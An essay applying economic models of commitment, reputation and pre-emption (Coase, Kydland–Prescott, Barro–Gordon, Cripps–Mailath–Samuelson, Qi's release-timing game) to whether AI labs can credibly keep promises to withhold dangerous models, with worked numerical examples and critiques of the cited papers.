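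Fanning (2022), in *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, explains the reasoning. Suppose every buyer has an alternative worth 0.2. Some buyers are considering waiting for a lower price, and the one who values the good least values it at 0.6. The seller will not charge less than 0.4 tomorrow, because all of these buyers would accept that price. The buyer who values the good least therefore gains at most 0.2 by waiting. The alternative is worth the same amount today, so this buyer takes it immediately. The same reasoning then applies to the next buyer, and so on until nobody is waiting and the seller has no reason to cut the price.

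If values run from 0 to 1, the seller charges 0.4, sells to the 40 per cent of buyers with values above 0.6, and earns 0.16. Without the alternative, and with δ = 0.99, it earned 0.045, so the alternative more than triples the seller's profit even though the seller loses some customers.

This result depends on the alternative always being available. Hwang and Li (2013), in *Coasian Bargaining with An Arriving Outside Option*, suppose instead that it turns up at a random time. Buyers can then sensibly wait, and Coase's reasoning returns. As price changes become more frequent, the opening price falls to the most that the least interested buyer would pay, given the chance of a better option later. Say this buyer values the good at 1, the alternative is worth 0.5 and takes a year to arrive on average, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The opening price falls to 1 − 0.5 × 1/(1 + 0.1), or about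 0.55. (If the seller cannot see whether the alternative has arrived, other outcomes are possible too.)

Fanning shows that the result also depends on only the seller making offers. In his model, the buyer can name a price too, and there is a tiny chance that either side will never change its demand. The seller can then charge no more than the value of the worst alternative any buyer has, or half the lowest value any buyer places on the good, whichever is larger. The published version, *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026), reaches the same limit. In the example, this limit would reduce the price from 0.4 to 0.2 and the profit from 0.16 to 0.12.

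AI customers can switch to another lab's model, but they don't have to leave for good. A software company can use several hosted models at once and move its work back when one of them improves. When only one lab offers a new capability, its customers also can't know when a rival will match it, which is closer to Hwang and Li's case than to Board and Pycia's. Outside options therefore probably do little to help a lab keep its price up.

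### New customers and large customers

Coase assumes that all buyers are present from the start, but a lab can expect new ones. *Durable Goods Monopoly with Entry of New Consumers* (Sobel, 1991) adds an identical group of buyers in every period. Suppose one buyer who would pay 3 and one who would pay 1 arrive each month. A price of 3 brings in 3 a month, but the low-value buyers accumulate. By the third month, a price of 1 would attract three of them and the latest high-value buyer, bringing in 4. The seller has a growing incentive to hold a sale, and high-value buyers who expect one may wait for it.

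Sobel proves that if buyers and seller are patient enough, the seller's average profit can be anything above zero and below the maximum. But if they ignore past behaviour, the seller again cannot charge much more than the lowest buyer's value once it can change its price often. Sobel also shows that a seller who could commit would charge the ordinary monopoly price in every period.

New customers could make a lab's reputation more effective at holding it to its promises. Ausubel and Deneckere's seller had to keep lowering its price so that it always had future sales to protect. A lab in a growing market has future sales anyway, so it could lose business by breaking a promise even if it had already served all its current customers.

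Having only a few large customers can also help the seller. *The Effect of a Finite Time Horizon in the Durable Good Monopoly* (Berbeglia, Sloan and Vetta, 2018) gives an example with four buyers, who value a good at 100, 85, 80 and 50. A seller with one chance to sell charges 80 and earns 240. A seller with two chances charges 80 and then 50, sells to two buyers each time, and earns 260. The buyer who values the good at 85 cannot bring the price down by waiting, because the seller's best price for the three remaining buyers would still be 80. In a land market with millions of buyers, no single buyer's decision would affect the next price.

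Berbeglia and colleagues prove that a seller with a deadline can earn up to twice the ordinary monopoly profit in this way, if the buyers who value the product most buy first. The AI counterpart would be a lab that licenses its weights to a few large companies, rather than one that hosts its model, since hosted customers have to keep paying.

### Many capabilities in one subscription

A subscription to a general-purpose model covers programming, translation, legal drafting and much else. In *More Goods Means More Commitment*, Whitmeyer (2026) examines whether a seller who cannot commit can make up for it by selling many goods together. The buyer values each good at either a low amount ℓ or a high amount b, independently of the others. If the high amount has probability q, a good's average value is m = ℓ + q(b − ℓ).

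Let ℓ be 1, b be 3 and q be one half, so that m is 2. A single good is hard to price because it may be worth 1 or 3 to a buyer. A bundle of a hundred goods is worth 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If buyers had just one chance to buy, about 98 per cent of them would accept a price of 180 for the bundle.

When buyers can wait for a better offer, the outcome depends on how the number of goods, K, compares with everyone's patience. Whitmeyer's theorem has two limits:

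- If K(1 − δ) grows without bound, the seller's revenue per good approaches m and buyers keep almost nothing.
- If (1 − δ)eᴬᴷ shrinks to zero, where A is a constant that depends on ℓ, b and q, revenue per good falls to ℓ and buyers keep the difference between m and ℓ.

With enough goods, the seller can predict the bundle's value so accurately that it can price the bundle slightly below that value and expect almost every buyer to accept. But if buyers lose almost nothing by waiting, a buyer who values every good highly can imitate one who values them all at ℓ, and the seller's advantage disappears. The theorem gives no threshold between these outcomes. For a sense of scale, at an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, K(1 − δ) reaches 1 at about 520 goods if the seller can change its offer weekly, and at about 3,650 if it can change it daily.

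The seller also has to negotiate over all the goods together. If it negotiated over each separately, its revenue per good would fall to ℓ as buyers and seller became more patient, however many goods it had. Li's data broker has no reason to improve a full menu the next day, because the best menu serves every buyer immediately.

A lab that sells one subscription to everything resembles Whitmeyer's joint seller, although its customers' valuations are unlikely to be independent, because a company that values help with programming will usually value help with finding bugs too. The result offers little support for withholding a capability. Whitmeyer's seller maintains its revenue by selling the whole bundle to nearly everybody. A lab that removed a dangerous skill from its subscription would give up the revenue from that skill, and if it sold the skill separately to approved customers, it would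 again face the problem of pricing a single good.

### From a lower price to a looser restriction

In *Dynamic Monopoly Pricing With Multiple Varieties*, Buehler and Eschenbaum (2021) find a common cause behind many of these results. In their model, which covers both sales and rentals, prices fall only while the seller can still move some customers to an option they value more. Coase's landowner can do this until all the land is sold, but Board and Pycia's seller can't because everyone who refused the first price has left.

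A lab that restricts access deliberately turns away people who would pay. Once it has approved the hundred most trustworthy applicants, it is tempted to approve a slightly riskier hundred, and then another, just like the monopolist in Coase's argument.

Renting discourages a lab from cutting its price, but it does not discourage the lab from loosening a restriction on access in the same way. A lab that cuts its rental price earns less from every existing customer, while one that approves more customers at the same price keeps all its existing revenue unless existing customers were paying for exclusivity. A bank might pay for a head start in finding and repairing its software flaws, which would be worth less with every new user, but a customer who uses the model to write reports has no such reason to object to new users.

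Suppose a lab would earn a profit of 10 from each of four groups of applicants, and serving them would cause expected harm of 1, 4, 16 and 60 respectively. The lab expects to bear a quarter of any harm, through lawsuits and lost trust. Serving the third group would cost it 4 and serving the fourth would cost it 15, so it serves only the first three. If it had to bear all the harm, it would serve only the first two.

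The lab would choose the same three groups on the first day, so its plan is time-consistent so far. The problem arises if somebody rewards the lab in advance for promising to stop at two. For example, a government might hold off on a law, or a bank might pay extra for its head start. Once the lab has the reward, it can still gain 6 by admitting the third group.

Coase's price collapses because buyers wait for a lower one, but this mechanism does not apply to a lab's restrictions on who can use its model. Applicants the lab has turned down may hope for access, but they have no offer to refuse. Approved customers have no reason to delay, since their own terms would not improve if the lab later admitted riskier users. We should therefore expect restrictions to loosen one decision at a time rather than collapse suddenly as Coase predicted prices would.

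A looser restriction brings in people who pose more risk, but they need not be people who value the product less, as the buyers brought in by a price cut are. A criminal gang that expects to extort millions with a software flaw might pay more for the model than a hospital could afford, so a high price could keep out the hospital and let in the gang. The harm may also be very uneven, since one attacker among the last hundred users could do more damage than all the earlier users combined.

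The biggest difference between Coase's seller and an AI lab is who is harmed when they cannot commit. Coase's seller loses money because buyers foresee the price cuts and refuse to pay much from the start, so it would gladly pay for a commitment device. Most people who would suffer from a misused model are not the lab's customers, so they cannot punish the lab by refusing to buy, even if they foresee the looser restrictions just as clearly. Unless governments, insurers or worried customers penalize the lab for being untrustworthy, it may have little reason to bind itself.

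The table compares the assumptions behind Coase's argument with the three kinds of release.

| Coase's assumption | Hosted access | Restricted release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One purchase gives lasting use | No, though what users learn can last | No, though what users learn can last | Yes, a copy keeps working |
| The seller can keep changing its terms | Yes | Yes, including who may use the model | No, the lab cannot recall copies |
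| Buyers can gain by waiting | Hardly, since they lose the use of the model meanwhile | Hardly for approved users; others have no offer to refuse | Only before publication, if they expect a free copy |
| Serving more people leaves earlier revenue intact | No for a price cut, which existing customers also get | Yes for wider access at the same price, unless earlier users paid for exclusivity | Does not apply, since everyone gets access at once |
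| The seller can supply everyone immediately | Not if computing power is scarce | Not if computing power is scarce | Yes, users supply the computers |
| All buyers are present from the start and have no alternative | No, new customers arrive and others switch | No, new applicants arrive and rivals may catch up | Does not apply, since nobody has to buy |
| Only the buyer and seller bear the consequences | No | No | No |

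## Why a sincere safety promise can later be dropped

A lab can break a promise even if its goals and beliefs haven't changed. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained how this happens to governments, in research that helped earn them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. Their argument requires only that people act before the government does, based on what they expect it to do, so it holds even without greed, ignorance or competition.

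### Houses on a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the example of a government that would prefer to have no houses on a flood plain but would protect any that people built there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that living by the river is worth 5 to the owners, floods would do 12 of damage, and dams to prevent the damage would cost taxpayers 8. With no houses, nobody gains or loses. Once the houses are there, society loses 7 without dams and 3 with them, so a government that cares about its citizens builds the dams. The owners foresee this, so they build their houses and gain 5 at the taxpayers' expense. If they had been certain that the government would not build dams, they would have expected to lose 7 and stayed away.

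The government wanted the same thing throughout and knew all the facts from the start. It could announce that it would never build dams, but nobody would believe it. Kydland and Prescott point out that a law against building houses on the flood plain would solve the problem.

The difference between the two plans shows up in the mathematics. Let x₁ be what citizens do first, g₂ the policy the government chooses afterwards, x₂ the citizens' later reaction, and S the welfare the government wants to maximise. A government that waits until the second period to choose its policy sets

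∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂g₂) = 0

The best plan made in advance satisfies a longer condition:

∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂g₂) + (∂x₁/∂g₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The extra term measures how people's expectations about policy affect what they do beforehand. In the flood plain example, it is the effect of expected dams on house building. By the time the government decides whether to build the dams, the houses are already there, so the government leaves this effect out of its decision.

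Kydland and Prescott stress that the government considers the entire future each time it decides, so the problem is not short-sightedness. The problem is that when the government later makes a decision, nothing makes it consider how that decision influenced people who acted earlier. Their surprising discovery was that this happens even in a society of identical households. Citizens' complaints about a greedy despot, by contrast, are easy to understand, as Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*.

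A well-meaning lab could face a similar problem to the one in the flood-plain example. Suppose banks expect the lab to release a model that finds software flaws, so they put off expensive repairs to their old systems. Withholding the model would then leave the banks exposed, which gives a lab that cares about them a good reason to release it. If the banks had been sure that the lab would withhold the model, they would have paid for the repairs.

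### Why the central bank cannot keep surprising people

The best-known application of this argument is to inflation. A central bank that creates more inflation than people expect can raise employment for a while, because employers and workers have already agreed on wages. It also reduces the real value of the government's debt. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, write the cost to society in each period as

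z = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and a and b are positive numbers. The first term is the harm done by inflation, which rises faster than inflation itself. The second is the benefit of a surprise.

When the bank acts, people have already formed their expectations, so it treats πᵉ as fixed and minimises the cost by choosing π = b/a. But people can work this out, so they expect b/a, and society gets the inflation without the benefit of a surprise. If a is 1 and b is 4, inflation is 4 per cent and the cost is 8.

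A bank that could bind itself to zero inflation would reduce the cost to 0. If people expected zero inflation and the bank then chose 4 per cent, the cost would be −8, which is a net gain. The bank cannot do this regularly, because it would have to keep fooling people. But the possibility of that gain stops people from believing a promise of zero inflation.

### A lab that profits from being trusted

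The next example is a lab that promises to withhold dangerous models. The numbers are again invented, and the lab has no competitors. If outsiders trust the lab, it earns 10 a year, because customers who want a careful supplier buy from it and governments regulate it lightly. Each year it has a 0.3 probability of developing a dangerous model, which would earn it another 20 if released. At the start of each year, outsiders decide whether to trust the lab, before anyone knows whether it will develop one.

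The table compares the lab's average earnings with the costs in Barro and Gordon's model.

| Outsiders expect | The lab or bank then | Lab's average earnings per year | Central bank's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kept promise | Breaks it | 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 16 | −8 |
| A kept promise | Keeps it | 10 | 0 |
| A broken promise | Does as expected | 0.3 × 20 = 6 | 8 |

The lab faces the same problem as in the earlier two-step game. It would rather keep its promise and earn 10 than be distrusted and earn 6. But once a dangerous model exists, releasing it adds 20 whether or not outsiders trusted the lab. Outsiders foresee the release and distrust the promise, so the lab earns an average of 6.

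When the lab makes the promise, it already knows that a dangerous model will probably arrive within a few years and roughly how much that model will be worth. Judging the lab's sincerity is the wrong way for an outsider to predict its behaviour.

### How much a good name can hold back

The lab has to earn trust again every year, so it may keep its promise in order to protect its future income. For a central bank, Barro and Gordon compare the temptation, which is what the bank gains today by creating surprise inflation, with the enforcement, which is the present value of what it loses when people stop believing it. In their main example, people distrust the bank for one period and then trust it again.

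With a = 1 and b = 4, the temptation to abandon zero inflation is 8 and the enforcement is 8δ. Since the discount factor δ is below 1, the threat is always slightly too weak. A less ambitious promise can succeed, however, because the bank gains less by breaking it. The lowest inflation rate the bank can credibly promise is

π* = (b/a)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

This is about 0.2 per cent if δ is 0.9 and 1.3 per cent if δ is 0.5. By analogy, a lab that cannot credibly promise to withhold every dangerous model might still credibly promise to withhold some of them.

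One year of distrust would cost the lab in the example less than 4, far too little to deter a release worth 20. Suppose instead that outsiders never trust it again. It then loses 10 − 6 = 4 in every later year, so it keeps its promise if

20 ≤ 4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ + … = 4δ/(1 − δ)

which requires δ to be at least 20/24, or about 0.83. This corresponds to an interest rate of 20 per cent a year. By withholding the model, the lab gives up 20 now to protect an income of 4 a year, so it will do this only if it is satisfied with a 20 per cent return.

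*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that even a company that wants to develop AI safely cannot credibly promise to maintain its standards without outside enforcement. This is true of the lab in the example if its discount factor is below 0.83. Above that level, customers and governments can enforce the promise themselves by withdrawing their trust.

At a discount factor of 0.9, customers would have to distrust a supplier for eight years to outweigh a gain of 20 from breaking its promise. They might not stay away that long if they need its product. Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way to tell how long distrust will last. They can say only that it must last for some time, because a central bank that could restore its reputation at once would have nothing to fear from breaking its promise.

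### When the stakes rise or the future shrinks

Suppose that releasing a dangerous model now earns 30 instead of 20. The lab's average income without trust rises from 6 to 9, so it loses only 1 a year by breaking its promise. The condition becomes

30 ≤ δ/(1 − δ)

and δ must be at least 0.97, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 3 per cent. Few companies are that patient. Once a release earns more than about 33, the lab does better without trust than with it, and no amount of patience will make it keep the promise.

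Higher stakes weaken the promise in two ways. They raise the profit from releasing the current model, and they raise what the lab can expect to earn after losing trust, since it can sell later dangerous models too. If only the current model were worth 30 and later ones were still worth 20, a discount factor of 0.88 would be enough to sustain the promise. More frequent dangerous models also weaken the promise. If they arrive with a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.3 and still earn 20 each, the required discount factor rises from 0.83 to 0.91.

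Barro and Gordon expect surprise inflation in wartime, when governments badly need money and care less about the distant future. In their model, the central bank may accept some economic harm to keep inflation unexpectedly low in quiet years, so that it can surprise people with high inflation in an emergency. A lab's record could similarly mislead outsiders if the lab has only withheld models that few customers wanted, because it has not shown whether it would withhold a model in high demand.

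The risk of going out of business matters as much as impatience. A lab that faces an interest rate of 5 per cent and a 15 per cent chance of failing each year has an effective discount factor of 0.85/1.05, or 0.81. This is too low to support the promise even at the original stakes of 20.

A safety promise is less credible when the final year is known than when it is uncertain. If everyone knows that the lab's owners will sell it and leave after five years, no one has reason to trust the promise in the fifth year. Keeping it in the fourth year then earns the owners no future trust, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, as it did for the durable-goods seller with a foreseeable last sale. The people running a lab may also treat a model's release as the last round if they come to believe that this single model will decide the future of their industry.

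This reasoning assumes that outsiders know exactly what motivates the lab. If they think it might be one of the rare labs that keep their promises no matter what they lose by it, a lab that cares only about money can gain by imitating one. Economists showed in the early 1980s that this kind of doubt can support cooperation in the early rounds of a game, even if all the players know when it will end.

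### Breaches that outsiders can hardly see

The analysis so far assumes that outsiders notice every broken promise. A public release is hard to miss, but a lab could also quietly approve riskier customers or weaken a safety filter. If outsiders detect only half of such breaches, the expected punishment halves, and the lab in the original example would need a discount factor of at least 0.91 to keep its promise.

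*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves a stronger result. One long-lived player deals with a succession of partners who each play once. Instead of the player's actions, the partners see a public signal that is more likely to be good if the player behaved well. In the simplest example, the long-lived player gets 2 if it behaves well and the partner trusts it, 3 if it exploits that trust, and 1 if it behaves badly and the partner distrusts it. The partners don't know whether the player is a committed type that always behaves well or an ordinary one that maximises its own payoff.

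An ordinary player cannot imitate a committed one forever. If its partners were sure that even an ordinary player would behave well, they would blame a bad signal on bad luck. Misbehaving would then not hurt the player's reputation, so it would have no reason to behave well. An ordinary player must therefore misbehave at least some of the time, and the signals gradually reveal that it is ordinary. Cripps and colleagues prove that its partners almost surely learn the truth in the end, however patient the player is.

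A lab with an excellent reputation is especially tempted to make small breaches. Suppose that outsiders see a suspicious incident in one month out of ten if a lab is committed, and in two out of ten if it is cutting corners. If they were 50 per cent sure that it was committed, one incident would reduce their confidence to 33 per cent. If they were 99 per cent sure, it would fall only to 98 per cent. Continued corner-cutting would still bring their confidence down from 99 to 50 per cent eventually, but this would take about a hundred months on average.

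The theorem puts no limit on how long a reputation takes to disappear, and a hundred months is a long time in the AI industry, so a developer's reputation could last as long as a particular model matters, whether it protects the public or misleads them. With perfect monitoring, a good reputation can last indefinitely, because a single breach would reveal the truth about the developer. Better inspection therefore makes restraint more durable and easier to verify.

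Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can also last if something keeps renewing people's doubts about the player's type. New managers or owners might have this effect in a lab. Outsiders could no longer rely on what they had learned about the previous managers, so the new ones would have to earn their trust.

Another problem is mistaken punishment. Barro and Gordon note that if events outside the central bank's control also affect inflation, people will sometimes punish a bank that kept its word. Punishing it forever would then do too much harm, so the best punishment probably ends at some point. A lab could likewise lose its customers' trust after a theft or an act of misuse that it had tried to prevent. If customers forgive it sooner, these mistakes do less harm, but the lab also has less reason to keep its promises.

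### What a sacrifice can prove

A patient lab that intends to keep its promise wants to distinguish itself from an impatient one that does not. One way is to give up something the impatient lab would be unwilling to lose.

Suppose one lab has a discount factor of 0.9 and another has 0.7, and outsiders can't tell which is which. Trust is worth 4 a year to the patient lab, or 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 in total. The impatient lab would gain 10 a year from trust, but only until its first dangerous model arrived and it broke its promise. If trust has a 0.7 chance of surviving each year, and the lab's discount factor is also 0.7, trust is worth 10/(1 − 0.7 × 0.7), or about 20, to that lab. If a lab gives up 30 to win outsiders' trust, they can infer that it is the patient one. They can't infer this from a sacrifice of 10, because either lab would make it.

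The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI in a report called *Decoding Intentions*, published in October 2023. CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down. The report describes four kinds:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment in front of an audience that may punish a retreat, such as a promise to test models.
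- Sunk costs are priced in from the start, such as the cost of building a testing facility.
- Instalment costs fall due in the future, such as the cost of continued verification.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start but can be recovered over time, depending on what the sender does, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret.

One of the report's examples was Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. The report classified the lost revenue as an instalment cost. It argued that the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible by showing that the company was willing to avoid the rush that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT.

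The delay was evidence about Anthropic's priorities at the time, but it did not bind the company afterwards. Revenue already lost does not change the value of releasing the next model, which in the example is still 20. It is also unclear how much the delay cost, so outsiders could not tell whether a less careful company would have accepted the same loss. Of the four kinds of signal, only tying hands directly makes it worse for a company to back out later, and it works only if the audience actually punishes companies that do.

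*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises the question of how easily a company could send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to indicate. A company can't fake a delay, but it may delay for reasons other than safety, such as unfinished software or a shortage of chips. The meaning of a signal can also change. If customers start to reward companies for delaying dangerous models, a delay becomes partly advertising.

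An analysis from Fudan University is similarly sceptical of Anthropic and describes its safety narrative as reinforcing its market position. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public, and the same doubt applies to that decision. If restraint is good for business, it is weaker evidence that a lab is willing to make sacrifices. But it also gives the lab a stronger reason to continue, because a lab whose business depends on trust has more to lose by breaking its promise.

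### Paying to make an exception

An escape clause can carry a penalty for using it. In 1992 the political scientist Susanne Lohmann analysed such an arrangement for central banks. A politician appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the politician does, but can still dismiss the banker by accepting a penalty. In ordinary times, interfering is not worth the penalty, so the banker can keep inflation low. In a severe crisis, the politician would accept it, and the banker, knowing this, gives way just far enough to avoid dismissal.

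The penalty for making an exception therefore influences behavior even when no one incurs it. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, argues that a good institution sets this penalty low enough that an exception is sometimes worthwhile, but high enough that it often isn't. In a lab, a board or trust might play the banker's role, and a forfeited deposit could serve as the penalty.

Suppose the lab in the example must pay 25 whenever it releases a dangerous model. It will withhold an ordinary one worth 20 but release an exceptional one worth 40. That release is welcome if the high value comes from hospitals needing the model to stop an attack on their computers, but not if it comes from the model appealing to criminals as well as legitimate customers.

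The central banks in these models avoid this problem because they share the public's preferences. Barro and Gordon explicitly give their bank the preferences of a representative citizen, so if it is willing to accept a large penalty for an exception, the public need must be great. A lab's willingness to accept the penalty shows only that the release is profitable. A fixed penalty for exceptions therefore works less well for a lab than for a central bank, unless the lab also has to pay for any harm its model does.

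Lohmann argues that flexibility can also come from an audience that can tell a good excuse from a bad one. From 1973, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a target each year for money supply growth. It regularly missed the target but explained why to a small group of experts, and its reputation did not suffer. Ordinary voters could have punished the government much more severely, but most did not follow the details. The best arrangement often combines several audiences, because those who understand an excuse may have little power to punish a bad one.

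AI labs also face a divided audience. Independent safety researchers may understand why a lab made an exception, but they buy too little from it for their disapproval to hurt it much. Large customers and governments have more power over the lab but may be unable to judge its explanation. A lab's exceptions are therefore more credible if the researchers can examine the evidence and the customers and governments listen to them.

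### A minimum standard with freedom above it

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) ask how much freedom people should leave their later selves. They consider someone who plans to save but knows the temptation to spend will come, and who also expects to learn something useful before deciding, such as how urgently they need the money. Fixing every purchase in advance would remove the temptation but also prevent the person from using what they had learned.

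In the model, the later self chooses spending c and saving k to maximise θU(c) + βW(k), where U and W are the values of spending and saving. θ is the urgency of the need, and β is below 1 because the later self gives too little weight to saving. The earlier self would maximise θU(c) + W(k). A later self with need θ therefore spends as much as the earlier self would have chosen to spend if the need were θ/β.

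Suppose needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and β is 0.6. A later self with a need of 0.9 spends as if it were 1.5. The earlier self would disapprove, but a need of 1.5 is possible, and Amador and colleagues write that such people "can make a case for their preferences". A later self with a need of 1.2 spends as if it were 2, which is more than any possible need could justify.

Amador and colleagues prove that the best plan always includes a minimum level of saving. Under a condition that holds when needs are evenly spread, the plan requires nothing else, and people should be free to save more. The minimum should suit the average need of the people it constrains. In this example, it constrains the six people in seven whose need is above about 0.64. If the temptation were weaker, with β at 0.9, it would constrain only about 27 per cent.

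For AI, the result suggests, by inference, that a minimum safety standard is better than a detailed plan for every future model. A lab might promise never to release a model above a certain level of danger without specified safeguards, but remain free to be more careful. The stronger the lab's temptation to release, the more often the minimum should constrain its decisions.

A compromise is necessary because only the later self knows how urgent the need is. If an outsider could observe and verify that urgency, a contract could specify the right amount of saving for each case and leave no room for temptation. Similarly, reliable independent tests of a model's dangers would let a lab make a more flexible promise without making it less credible.

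### Telling temptation from learning

When a lab wants to drop a promise, outsiders need to know whether it has learned something or is giving in to temptation. A useful test is whether the lab would still have wanted the promise kept if it had known the new facts when it made the promise.

The test is whether the earlier self, before anyone trusted it, would have written an exception for these facts into the original promise, knowing that customers and governments would read it. The question has to be put at that point because, if the earlier self already had that trust and considered only the next step, it too would release the model and take the extra 20.

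Suppose the lab's reason for dropping its promise is that it has developed a dangerous model and releasing it would be very profitable. A promise with an exception for this case would have been worthless, because outsiders would not have trusted the lab and it would have earned 6 a year instead of 10. When the lab made the promise, it would therefore have wanted the promise kept even in this case, so dropping it now is giving in to temptation.

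Now suppose independent tests show that the model cannot do the dangerous things the lab had feared. When the lab made its promise, it would gladly have included an exception for harmless models, and outsiders would have trusted it just as much. In this case the lab has learned something, and nobody benefits if it keeps withholding the model.

Outsiders will often find it hard to judge whether a lab has good reason to drop a promise, because the lab can look for evidence that supports what it already wants to do. It may run more tests when the first results are inconvenient, or decide after seeing the results that its original definition of danger was too strict. Outsiders have less reason to worry if the lab stated in advance which findings would justify an exception and lets somebody else check them. But the lab cannot list every possibility. Lohmann makes a similar point about central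 banks, which can foresee that some events will surprise them but not what those events will be.

A rival's release is particularly hard to classify. If a competitor has already made the same dangerous capability available to everyone, withholding it may no longer protect anybody, and the lab might well have wanted an exception for this case when it made its promise. But if the competitor's model is weaker, or only a few customers can use it, a second release could still add to the danger. The lab would also have known when it made the promise that competitors were likely to catch up, so if the promise didn't mention them, the lab cannot easily claim to have been surprised.

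## How rivals turn waiting into a loss

A competitor can pressure a lab before releasing anything. If two labs are working on similar models and the first to release will win most of the customers, each has a reason to release early, a move economists call pre-emption.

### A race between two labs

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) adapts Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's 1985 model of when firms adopt a new technology. The paper is a preprint that Qi calls preliminary and incomplete, and some of its conclusions do not follow from its equations, but its basic game is still useful.

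Two firms start developing a model at time 0. Its quality at time t is 1 − e^(−γt), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. Each firm releases once, and quality stays where it was on that day. The first to release gets a share α of the market and the second gets the rest. If they release together, they split it equally. A firm that releases at time t earns

e^(−rt) × (1 − e^(−γt)) × its market share

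where r is the rate at which earnings lose value with delay. Let γ be 1, r be 0.1 and α be 0.6.

A firm with no competitor keeps developing until further improvement no longer makes up for the delay, at t = (1/γ) ln((γ + r)/r) = ln 11, or about 2.40. Quality is then 0.91, and the whole market is worth 0.715.

If two firms both waited until 2.40, each would earn half of 0.715, or 0.358. But a firm that released a moment earlier would get 60 per cent of the market and earn 0.429. Its competitor can foresee this and plan to release even earlier, and so on. This stops when releasing first earns no more than releasing second. The second firm has no reason to hurry, so it releases at 2.40 and earns 0.4 × 0.715 = 0.286. Releasing first earns the same 0.286 at about t = 0.72, when quality is only 0.51.

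The table repeats the calculation for other values of α.

| First firm's share (α) | Time of first release | Quality at first release | Each firm's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.358 |
| 0.51 | 1.67 | 0.81 | 0.350 |
| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.286 |
| 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.215 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.143 |

Even a tiny advantage from releasing first is enough to start a race, because a firm loses almost no quality by releasing slightly before 2.40. If the advantage is large, both firms are worse off, since they use it up by releasing too soon.

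### What the second firm does

Qi concludes that both firms release at the early date. With α at 0.6, each would then earn 0.238, half of the market's value at 0.72. Either could earn 0.286 by waiting until 2.40 instead, so releasing together is not an equilibrium. Qi mentions in the appendix that the firms may randomise to avoid a tie, but treats the tie as the outcome in the main text. The condition that fixes the early date assumes that the second firm waits.

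The correction makes the race less harmful. Qi measures social welfare as the value of both releases minus the harm they do. In the paper's main example, where α is 0.7, welfare is −0.59 when both releases come at time 0.38, compared with 0.71 under the best possible timing. With the correction, one release comes at 0.38 and the other at 2.40, which raises welfare to about 0.06 and closes roughly half of that gap.

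It also removes Qi's reason for expecting competing labs to release at the same time. Qi's best evidence is that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released leading models in November 2025. Qi says they did so within six days, but the dates in the paper run from the 12th to the 24th. The labs may well have been reacting to one another, but this model does not explain why they would release together.

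A more basic limitation is that Qi assumes harm falls as quality rises. This assumption fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice because its developer has not finished testing it. But a model that finds software flaws becomes more dangerous as it improves, so waiting until 2.40 makes its release more harmful. Qi's game therefore explains why labs might skimp on testing, but not how long they should withhold a capability that already works.

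### Standards, delays and taxes

Qi uses the game to compare four remedies, and a minimum quality standard does best. In the example, the best release date for society is 2.64, slightly later than a monopolist would choose. If no model can meet the standard before then, neither firm can get ahead by releasing earlier. Both firms release at 2.64 and earn about 0.357 each, a quarter more than the 0.286 they earn in the race, so they should welcome a rule that binds them both.

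A tax equal to the harm does less, because it makes a poor model less profitable but still rewards the firm that releases first. In Qi's main example, the tax moves the first release from 0.38 to 0.78.

Qi claims that a compulsory waiting period lowers the quality of the models the public gets. If firms must submit their finished models for review and wait 0.3 units of time before release, Qi argues, they will submit 0.3 earlier to keep their place in the race, at 0.42 instead of 0.72, and quality will be 0.34 instead of 0.51. This assumes that a firm cannot improve its model during the review. Qi acknowledges the assumption and compares it to drug review, during which the manufacturer cannot change the formula.

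The claim fails even on that assumption. The review delays the first firm and the second by the same amount, so it reduces the earnings of both by 3 per cent, and being first and being second are still worth the same at 0.72. If firms cannot improve the model during the review, they submit it at 0.72, with a quality of 0.51, and release it at 1.02. If they can, they submit it at 0.42 and release it at 0.72 with the same quality as before. The review therefore postpones the release in the first case but not in the second, and it does not make the model worse in either.

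The fourth remedy is a voluntary promise to wait. Qi finds that firms ignore such promises when nothing enforces them, but credible ones can delay release to as late as 2.40. Each firm in the game releases only once, so nobody can punish a broken promise later, and Qi simply assumes that some punishment exists.

### When one promise is enough

With only two firms, a single credible promise would stop the race. If one firm binds itself not to release before time 2.40, the other no longer has to worry about being overtaken, so it keeps improving its model and releases just before then. The firm that made the promise earns 0.286 from second place, the same as it would have earned in the race.

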